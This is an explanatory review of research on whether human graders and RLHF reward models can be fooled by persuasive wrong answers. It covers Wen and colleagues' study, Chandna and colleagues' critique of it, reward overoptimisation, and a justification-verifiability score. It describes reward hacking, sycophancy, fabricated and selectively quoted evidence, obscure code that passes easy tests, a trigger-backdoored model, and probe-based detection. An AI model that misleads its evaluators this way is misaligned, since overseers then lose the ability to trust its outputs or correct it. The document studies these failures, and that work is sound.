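# Can people who grade reasoning step by step be misled by persuasive but wrong arguments?

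## What does a human step grader do, and how can a wrong argument win approval?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgment. People compare or mark a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they approved. A human step grader marks individual steps of the model's written reasoning as right or wrong, while other graders judge only the final answer or the text as a whole. Step grading should catch faulty reasoning that a quick look at the result would miss, but how much it catches depends on how well the grader can tell a sound step from one that is only well written.

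A probability problem shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? A version of the model GPT-4 reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The probability is the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of possible ones.
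2. Alice can pick any of five balls and Bob any of six, which makes 30 possible outcomes.
3. The bags match only if Alice and Bob have exchanged balls of the same colour.
4. There are five colours, so there are five ways to do that.
5. The probability is 5/30, or 1/6.

The right answer is 1/3. Once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, Bob holds two balls of that colour, and whichever of the two he returns, the bags match. Step 4 should therefore count ten ways. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) lists this solution among the mistakes that fooled its automatic step checker. GPT-4 got the problem right in only 18.5% of its attempts.

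An outcome grader has to decide whether 1/6 is correct. With an answer key, this takes a second and a computer can do it. Without one, the grader must either solve the problem or judge whether the solution looks like it was written by someone who did. A step grader makes five smaller decisions, each about whether a line is correct given the lines before it. A grader who misses the error in line 4 will find nothing wrong with line 5, because the division there is correct.

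Lightman and colleagues asked their graders to label each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct, easy to verify and moves the solution forward; a neutral one is acceptable but makes no progress. For most of the data, graders stopped at the first negative step. They had the correct final answer but no worked solution, so anyone marking the ball problem would have known that it contained an error. In an earlier experiment at DeepMind, described in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed graders a reference solution and asked them to identify the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Having the answer or a reference solution makes grading easier than it would be on a question nobody has yet answered.

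### From human judgments to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train AI systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. People chose between two clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned its goal from their choices. People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, so the rest of the training signal had to come from an automated source.

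*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for applying this method, known as RLHF, to language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, they let the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage uses rewards that a program can verify, such as a match with an answer key, so no person has to be convinced.

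A reward model of the standard kind learns from pairs. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where *r* is the model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If the people who supplied the preferences mostly chose right answers, the scores will follow whatever tends to accompany being right, and if the same people also liked a confident tone, the scores will follow that too.

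Outcome supervision is training feedback on the final answer or the whole output, while process supervision is feedback on each step of the reasoning that leads there. Reward models exist for both, and Lambert sums up the question for an outcome reward model as "Does this answer end up correct?" and for a process reward model as "Are the reasoning steps sound?" Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that their process reward model assigned to each step being correct.

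A persuasive argument cannot change a grade based on an answer key. But Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step grades and relied on people for them, which brings back human judgment that an answer key makes unnecessary. (Lambert mentions a partial workaround, restarting the solution from a given step and recording how the continuations end.) In return, grading steps, or process supervision, provides a check on solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which always pass when graded against an answer key. Uesato and colleagues counted these separately as "trace error", the share of problems with a correct final answer whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Where no answer key exists, outcome and process supervision both depend on human approval.

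### Truth, approval and the training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a disputed study of question answering and coding, distinguishes three rewards that talk of "human feedback" tends to conflate. The first is whether the answer is correct. Establishing this typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive to do at scale. The second is the approval of an individual person working under time pressure, who takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors and may accept a flawed answer because it is assertive or long. The third is the training reward, an automatic stand-in for that approval, usually a reward model. Only the training reward acts on the language model during RLHF.

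The solution to the ball problem earns a truth reward of zero, but the automatic checker, which stands in for the training reward, rated it highly. Approval depends on whether a reader with a few minutes to spare thinks of Bob's second ball.

Goodhart's law describes what happens when training pushes on such a stand-in. In its common wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the humans. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised against those. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and later fell. When the method was to draw many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score,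 the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's output. The curve peaks at α/2β and is back at its starting level at α/β. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later.

This experiment concerns the gap between the training reward and approval. Gao and colleagues also note that human labellers may pick an option that only appears to match what they want. Their set-up does not capture this second gap, because the gold model was right by definition, but it is the more worrying one for step graders. If training exploits a quirk of the reward model, such as the rare tokens Lambert mentions that happen to raise the score, people who read the output will see that something has gone wrong, and approval will drop. Readers get no such warning when the reward model has learned a weakness from people.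 If readers trust arguments that quote evidence, a reward model fitted to their preferences will also favour quotation. Training then makes quotation more frequent whether or not the quoted words support the conclusion. The next readers have the same habit and approve more often, so the training reward and approval both rise while the answers remain as wrong as before.

Wen and colleagues offer this mechanism as a hypothesis, and it depends on people and the reward model sharing the weakness. Being right also wins approval, and where that is the easiest way to score well, all three rewards can rise together.

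### What an approval figure leaves out

Two rates describe how well a grader does. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs, arguments or steps that the grader accepts as right. The false alarm rate is the share of correct ones in which the grader reports an error. ("Positive" here means acceptance. In work on error detection it often means the reverse, that someone has found a fault.)

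Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts 450 right ones and 150 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose training then makes the model's wrong answers more convincing without changing its accuracy, and the grader now accepts 60% of them. The grader still accepts 450 right answers but now accepts 300 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 60% to 75%, while the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75% to 60%.

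A developer who sees only the approval figure could conclude that the model had improved, because a real improvement can produce the same number. If the false positive rate had stayed at 30% and the model had become right 75% of the time, approval would also have been 75%.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | Wrong answers more convincing | Model more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 500 | 750 |
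| Right answers accepted | 450 | 450 | 675 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 | 300 | 75 |
| Approval | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 75% | 60% | 90% |

Accepted answers are less likely to be right when tasks are harder. With the same grader and a model that is right only 20% of the time, 43% of accepted answers are right before the change and 27% after it. Stricter grading doesn't help much either. If a grader accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 75% of accepted answers are right in the half-right case, the same as with the original grader. The false positive rate is lower, but the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%. A study that reports only one of the two rates therefore doesn't show whether its graders became more discerning or just stricter.

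### Selection without intent

A model can win approval for a wrong argument without setting out to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and learned from human feedback on how its behaviour looked. It came to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A robot can learn this without any notion of an audience, because movements that look like grasping from the camera's angle earn reward and become more frequent, even when the robot grasps nothing. To address the problem, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

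The same can happen with written arguments. Imagine that a model produces many wrong solutions to the ball problem. Some state outright that Bob has only one ball of the colour he received, and graders catch them. Others skip the point with a remark about five colours, and graders approve more of these, so each round of training makes them a little more common. Gao and colleagues sort proxy failures into four types. Only one, which they call adversarial, involves a model actively manipulating its proxy, and they did not think the models in their experiments could do this. A proxy can also fail without manipulation. For example, long answers may be better on average because informed writers have more to say, but training that rewards length will then produce length without the information.

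In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it favours sounding supportive or confident over being accurate.

### Planted, natural and training-selected errors

The remaining question is whether marking each step protects human graders better than marking the final answer. It could instead give a wrong argument more chances to pass, because each added step is another thing graders have to check and can get wrong. The evidence on this comes from errors that arose in quite different ways.

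Researchers plant some of the errors. They write a mistake into a sound argument, instruct a model to mislead, or train one to produce flawed work. This gives them control, because they know that the error is there and often exactly where. Other errors are natural, meaning that a model makes them while trying to solve the problem. The miscounted balls are a natural error, since Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. But they preferred to send graders wrong solutions that their current process reward model rated highly, so many of the natural errors in their data had already got past an automated grader.

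Training-selected errors persist because earlier outputs like them won approval. Unintended sophistry, in which ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, involves errors of this kind. These errors bear most directly on RLHF, but they are harder to study because an experimenter has to train a model against human judgments, or a substitute for them, and then test the result on people.

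Graders who are good at catching one kind of error may still miss another. Someone who plants a mistake has to guess what a grader will overlook, but training on approval doesn't depend on that guess, because the graders' past decisions already show what they overlook.

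## Did training on human approval teach models to mislead people in question answering and coding?

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Wen and colleagues had people judge two small language models' outputs from before and after training on human approval (RLHF), using tasks with known answers. They concluded that the training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that the training setup left out information the models needed to learn the right answers. When they reran one experiment with that information, a newer model and new prompts, training made the model more accurate.

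### Two tasks and three training rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Each question has four possible answers, and Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between the two and write an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers.

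In the coding task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem has unit tests, 34 on average, which run the program on a given input and compare its output with the expected output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For question answering, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate. For coding, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then used reinforcement learning to train both models to score higher on an automatic reward.

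The question-answering experiments used two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers with arguments, taken from another debate experiment. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models the same question and pick the better reply.

No comparable body of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the researchers wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 unit tests per program, all with simple inputs. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, where the simplest tests were those that the largest number of the initial model's programs could pass. This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more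 closely than actual correctness did (0.49). But the researchers built the evaluators' reliance on simple tests into the rule by hand, whereas the reward models for question answering had to learn any weaknesses from the human data.

### The evaluators

The researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers and kept 35 after a training round. They dropped those with very low accuracy, especially anyone who blindly agreed with the model. Most of those they kept were teachers, writers, editors or students. To judge the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly computing and electronics students with Python experience, and kept 10. They dropped some for carelessness and others for submitting explanations that looked like ChatGPT's. The final evaluators were probably harder to fool than the average paid rater.

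Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know which model had produced an output, and none of them judged the same question twice.

A correct verdict on an answer earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. For programs, pay also depended on how confident the evaluator claimed to be:

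| Verdict on a program | 100% confident | 75% confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $9 | $4 | $2 |
| Incorrect | $1 | $2 | $2 |

Someone who thinks a verdict has a 60% chance of being right can expect to earn $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. Their main results use only the direction of the verdict, counting any confidence above 50% that an output was correct as approval and everything else, including "unsure", as rejection.

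For each data set, the evaluators judged outputs from the initial and the trained model on 250 questions. Both models were right or both were wrong on 200 of these, in balanced numbers, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for the models' outputs in general. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so a rise in that rate cannot be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

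### More approval without more right answers

Approval rose in all three setups, and so did the evaluators' errors.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
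| Share of evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for that rise | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, while approval rose by 9.4. Correctness hardly changed in the other two setups.

These figures are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Every approved output is either right or wrong, and every mistaken verdict is either a wrong output approved or a right one rejected. If *A* is the approval rate, *E* the evaluators' error rate and *c* the share of outputs that are right, then the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved is

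W = (A + E − c) / 2

With the general reward model, *W* rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points. Evaluators approved 94 more answers in every 1,000 after training, and about 93 of those were wrong. In coding, they approved 143 more programs in every 1,000, and if correctness stayed level, almost none of those worked.

The task-specific reward model had a different effect. Approval rose by only 60 per 1,000, but if correctness again stayed level, evaluators approved about 108 more wrong answers and about 48 fewer right ones. The false alarm rate must then have risen along with the false positive rate, so evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not simply more generous. Their error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing, though some of those errors may be hesitation, since answering "unsure" about a right answer counts as a mistake.

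A few gullible evaluators could have produced averages like these. To check, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rates on the two models using a paired t-test, which gives the probability of an average rise at least this large if training had made no difference. For question answering, that probability is 0.003 with either reward model. For coding, where the test included ten people, it is just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

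Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the other model's. Those judging answers used their full three minutes for both models. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it, which were also more varied. When evaluators approved a wrong answer from the trained model, they were more often fully confident. For wrong programs, the increase was mostly in approvals given with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers are reluctant to call any difficult program free of bugs.

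Reinforcement learning could make outputs more convincing whatever it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained further models on true correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test, and had evaluators judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger increase there. For question answering, though, the true reward also ignored the argument, so nothing encouraged the model to explain itself well, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Poor explanations mislead fewer people but also make right answers harder to recognise.

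### How the wrong outputs convinced people

The initial question-answering model also invented evidence, but it often did so badly. One question was whether redirecting money towards open-access journals could improve publications overall or increase publishers' funds. Both models wrongly chose the second answer. The initial model argued in general terms that open access might free up money or attract more authors. The trained model presented two long passages as quotations, with named economists and estimates of what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." But gains to a national economy are not evidence that publishers would have more money, so the argument would fail even if every figure were genuine.

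In other cases the model quoted real text selectively. A question about a science-fiction story asked whether the ruling Belphins were robots or an alien race, and both the initial and the trained model chose the wrong answer, aliens. An evaluator noticed that the initial model's quotation was irrelevant to the question. But the evaluator accepted the trained model's quotations, writing that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Checking quotations against the passage doesn't help with an error like this, because the quoted words are there, so the evaluator has to know what else the story contains.

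Training also removed some of the signs that had helped evaluators catch wrong answers. The initial model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, while the trained model defended the same choice throughout. The initial model's arguments contained blatant causal fallacies, but the trained model's fallacies were subtle enough that its arguments seemed coherent. Consistency is normally a reasonable thing to look for in an argument, but training had made it common in wrong arguments too.

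Training made the model's programs harder to follow, which matters for anyone who checks reasoning line by line. In one pair of incorrect programs, the initial model's passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The initial model had put its main logic into a separate function with a clear purpose, and evaluators quickly found the mistake there. The trained model had written nested loops and conditions without dividing them into functions. Evaluators could not understand the code, so they relied on running tests. Every test they ran passed, and they approved the program.

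Wrong programs from the trained model generally contained fewer helper functions and scored higher on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. They often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first one. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that experienced reviewers look for first. In a problem about giving change in a cinema queue, the initial model's program tried to look up customers who might not exist, and evaluators caught the error immediately. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it guarded against this error and passed five tests.

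Because the code was hard to read, evaluators who could have checked how it worked in effect checked only its output on a few easy inputs. Training had rewarded the model for succeeding on inputs like these, so the tests were poor at catching errors. The evaluators were free to read the code but didn't have to grade it line by line. Whether doing so would have exposed the mistake depends on whether they could have understood each line.

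### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues contrast their findings with intended sophistry, where researchers deliberately induce misleading behaviour to study it. For example, one study they cite prompted a model to deceive people subtly, another trained a model to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and a third rewarded a model for known bad habits such as flattery. Such experiments can show what misleading output looks like and how to detect it, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

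A method that detects intended sophistry may also fail on the unintended kind. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In earlier research on the model with the trigger, a simple probe scored a random flawed program higher than a random sound one 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

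The failure is a reason not to rely on planted errors when testing a safeguard, but it doesn't rule out a probe that works. A model with a trigger switches between two kinds of behaviour, which gives a probe a distinct signal to detect. The RLHF-trained model has no such switch, and a model of this size may not internally represent the fault when it writes a faulty program.

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the models' misleading behavior was unintended. Wen and colleagues did not prompt their models to deceive or train them on examples of deception, and they describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. But if that pipeline left the models little to learn except persuasion, the result is closer to the experiments in deliberate deception from which they distinguish it.

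### What the training setup left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they question whether the experiment shows that incentive taking effect under realistic conditions.

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study by replacing human feedback with feedback from AI systems, and began by rerunning the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. At first they got the published result, in which the training reward rose and accuracy slipped. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that gives the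 same letter whatever the question can raise its score only by writing a better argument for that letter.

A possible reason is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86 to 88% of examples. To check GPT-4o's competence, they first had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it got 92 to 95% right. Because the standard was strict, some of the stories that failed may still have contained useful hints, but a model that has read only the opening of a story will mostly be guessing.

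The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story. Without it, a reward model cannot distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one, or a fair selection from a misleading one. It can only score an argument by how closely it resembles the ones people approved.

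Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix does leave the passage out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the inputs to the question-answering model, which did receive a shortened version, so even a careful reader could not have worked out the setup from the table.

In this setup the model had little chance of earning a high reward by answering correctly, because it rarely had the information it needed and the reward model could not identify correct answers. The rise in the false positive rate therefore seems much less surprising, and it is weaker evidence about training that does reward correct answers.

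Accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, which doesn't fit this account perfectly. If that run used the same shortened stories, either the stories or the answer options must have contained something a model could learn from. That would make the shortened stories a smaller part of the explanation, and the reward models that received no story a larger part.

The coding setup had milder problems. Prompts were limited to 384 tokens, but Chandna and colleagues found that 30 to 35% of problem descriptions were longer, so the model often had to write a program from an incomplete description. Its output was also limited to 384 tokens. A program cut off at the limit fails its tests, so the limit may have favoured dense code and contributed to the poor readability that led evaluators to misjudge the programs.

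Still, the coding reward depended on whether a program worked, at least on easy inputs, so the strongest part of the criticism doesn't apply to it. Chandna and colleagues say in the LessWrong version of their critique, posted on 1 December 2025, that they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the coding result. The coding experiment has other weaknesses, because it had ten evaluators and its reward was written to imitate their habits.

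### What the rerun establishes

To test their explanation, Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. The average story is longer than Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, whereas Wen and colleagues had asked for the answer first.

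Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed around 50%. Reward hacking no longer occurred as Chandna and colleagues define it, which is when the training reward rises while accuracy falls.

Besides restoring missing information, the new instructions told both models that a checker would mark every quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the main ways the original model had persuaded people. Flagging them is a sensible safeguard, but it means the rerun tested both the safeguard and the restored information.

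Chandna and colleagues then went back to shortening the stories for the model and withholding them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompting. Accuracy dropped to around the level of guessing, as they had expected, but the reward hacking did not return.

| Model and prompting | Stories | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | Fell slightly |
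| New | Full | Rose to 72% |
| New | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | Stayed near guessing |

The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. The first and last rows show that the reward hacking could disappear even without the story. Chandna and colleagues' experiment therefore contradicts the claim in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing stories. The change of model or prompting must account for at least part of the disappearance, and they did not test these separately. They reply that either explanation would show that the original finding is fragile, since it would depend on one older model or on details of the prompts. That is a fair point about how far the finding generalises, but it is a different argument from the one in their summary.

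Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also leaves out the problem that matters most for human graders, which is that a model's remaining errors can become harder to spot even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose accuracy had risen from 49% to 72%, and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people approved) had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as that rate did with the general reward model in the original study. Approved wrong answers would then have fallen from about 24% of all answers to 20%, even though each wrong answer was much more likely to be approved. Only people judging the outputs can show whether something like this happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

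They also reran only one of the three setups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it too learned without the story, but they did not train a corrected version. For coding, they examined the data and the released initial model but did not repeat the reinforcement learning. They cite limited computing resources, as each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

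### The original authors' reply

In the forum version, the original authors respond and stand by their claim. They describe their experiment as a model organism, a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They say the design included flawed reward models but not deception, because they never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that a training pipeline doesn't count as an attempt to elicit bad behaviour merely because its reward can be exploited, since human preference models in general can be exploited.

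They argue that the missing stories reflect realistic conditions, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article, and judges in earlier debate experiments on the same data could not read the story either. They note that some widely used training software truncates its inputs and that many companies may be unable to afford training on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can. They also acknowledge that intention comes in degrees and that people may reasonably disagree about what counts as intentional.

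Graders seldom read everything, but a person with three minutes and the passage on screen can search for a quotation or read the paragraph around it. Before training, evaluators in the study rejected more than half of the wrong answers under those conditions, so their verdicts carried some information about truth. A reward model without the passage is a much weaker judge than the people it stands for. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier debate experiments had help that the reward models lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, a second debater arguing the other side. Time pressure doesn't fully explain the choice to leave out the passage, because the people who supplied the verdicts for the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

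The defence of the shortened stories is weaker still. Withholding the story from a reward model can represent a grader who doesn't check, but shortening it for the model that has to answer doesn't represent anything about graders. It removes text the model needs to answer correctly, and a developer who noticed would normally fix that.

The appeal to a model organism is also hard to reconcile with the published paper, which presents its setup as standard practice and contrasts it with studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose. A model organism can be valuable, but it shows only that a problem can arise under the conditions built into it. The two sides did not agree on whether those conditions are common.

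### What still stands

The critique doesn't affect the human measurements. When both models got a question wrong, evaluators who did not know which model they were judging approved the trained model's output much more often. They had the passage in front of them or could run the code. Faults in the training setup may explain why the models wrote such outputs, but they don't change the finding that people believed them.

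The study is good evidence about what happens when training rewards plausibility and gives little reward for being right. After such training, people with a few minutes per item accept about 18 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong outputs. The study is poor evidence for how often RLHF creates those conditions. In question answering, most of the information the models needed to learn the truth was missing, and restoring it, along with the other changes, improved accuracy a lot. That criticism applies less to the coding result, but fewer people took part in that test, and no one has repeated it with the full problem descriptions.

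Some of the conditions could well occur outside an experiment. A reward model may lack access to the document that a question is about, and a problem may be too hard for the model to solve. It could then again be easier for a model to learn to give convincing answers than correct ones. But this is an inference from how the effect arises, and the effect sizes in this study do not apply to a pipeline that gives its models better information.

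Wen and colleagues also note that they tested only two kinds of task and did not compare more and less capable evaluators or vary the time allowed. They asked evaluators only for a verdict on the whole output, and leave open whether evaluators who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead. For example, an evaluator could approve the argument about open-access journals without having to say whether the sums of money in the quotations had anything to do with publishers.

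## What other evidence shows preference training making errors harder to spot?

Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from the same models before and after training. The other evidence is less direct, and most of it comes from language models used in place of human readers, a simulated shop, and a chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew. Overall, it suggests that training on preferences makes a model's answers more convincing whether they are right or wrong. The same training often makes more of the answers right, so a useful measure has to separate the two effects.

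### A score for justifications

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of "error verifiability", meaning how well a model's written justification lets a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The justification includes only the reasoning or explanation the user sees.

The measure needs two verdicts on each answer. For the first, a rater (a person or a language model) sees only the question and the answer. For the second, the rater also sees the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater accepted it without the justification. They then work out how often the second verdict is correct within each group, and average the four results:

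v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the justification | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The balanced score is 0.69. The rater reached 70 correct verdicts without the justifications and 83 with them, but the whole gain came from accepting more right answers. The rater accepted ten wrong answers in both cases, because the justifications helped the rater catch three errors but led the rater to miss three others.

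Equal weights matter because most answers from a good model are right. A rater who accepted everything would be correct on 80 of these 100 answers, and on more if the model improved. That rater would score 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for a balanced score of 0.5 however accurate the model is. But a group of a handful of answers counts as much as a group of hundreds, so a few verdicts in the small group can move the score a long way.

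### Before and after preference training

Zhu and colleagues applied the score to successive versions of two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The base version has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation adjusts it towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs, without a separate reward model. The last version is the one the developers released. Three other language models acted as raters. These are the results on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems:

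| Version | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers first accepted: share caught with the justification | Wrong answers first rejected: share still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, base | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Tulu, fine-tuned | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Tulu, preference-optimised | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Tulu, released | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |
| OLMo, base | 0.308 | 0.672 | 0.442 | 0.909 |
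| OLMo, fine-tuned | 0.614 | 0.799 | 0.612 | 0.857 |
| OLMo, preference-optimised | 0.749 | 0.782 | 0.574 | 0.808 |
| OLMo, released | 0.754 | 0.781 | 0.541 | 0.820 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises while verifiability stagnates. This fits the results after supervised fine-tuning, when the balanced score changes by less than 0.06 on each of their four benchmarks. But over training as a whole the score rises, with both models' released versions scoring 0.05 to 0.13 higher than their base versions on every benchmark.

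The paper gives most weight to the fall from 0.717 to 0.602 when preference optimisation follows fine-tuning. It attributes the fall to preference optimisation making all of a model's responses more fluent, so that justifications for wrong answers lose the flaws that used to give them away. But this figure is shaky, because the paper reports scores of 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 in different places for the released Tulu model, with the same group and benchmark, and the spread between them is about twice the size of the fall.

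The pattern across benchmarks is more convincing. Two models and four benchmarks give eight comparisons between the fine-tuned and preference-optimised versions. In all eight, raters were less likely after preference optimisation to keep rejecting wrong answers that they had rejected without the justification. In six, they also caught fewer of the wrong answers they had first accepted. But in all eight they became better at recognising right answers they had first rejected, by 0.11 on average, so the balanced score fell only on GSM8K and rose on the other three benchmarks. If preference optimisation makes every justification more persuasive, we would expect raters to accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

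The losses on wrong answers may have another explanation. A model that has become more accurate gets different questions wrong, probably harder ones, and a rater may miss errors on hard questions however the justification reads. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. Zhu and colleagues also do not examine whether the two models learned from people's preferences or another model's, so their result concerns preference training in general more than human approval.

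### More accurate models often score lower

The same problem affects their comparison of seven models. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B was right 78% of the time and had a balanced score of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.569. The gap in scores comes almost entirely from the wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that raters had first accepted, they caught 60% after reading Llama's justifications but only 7% after reading DeepSeek's.

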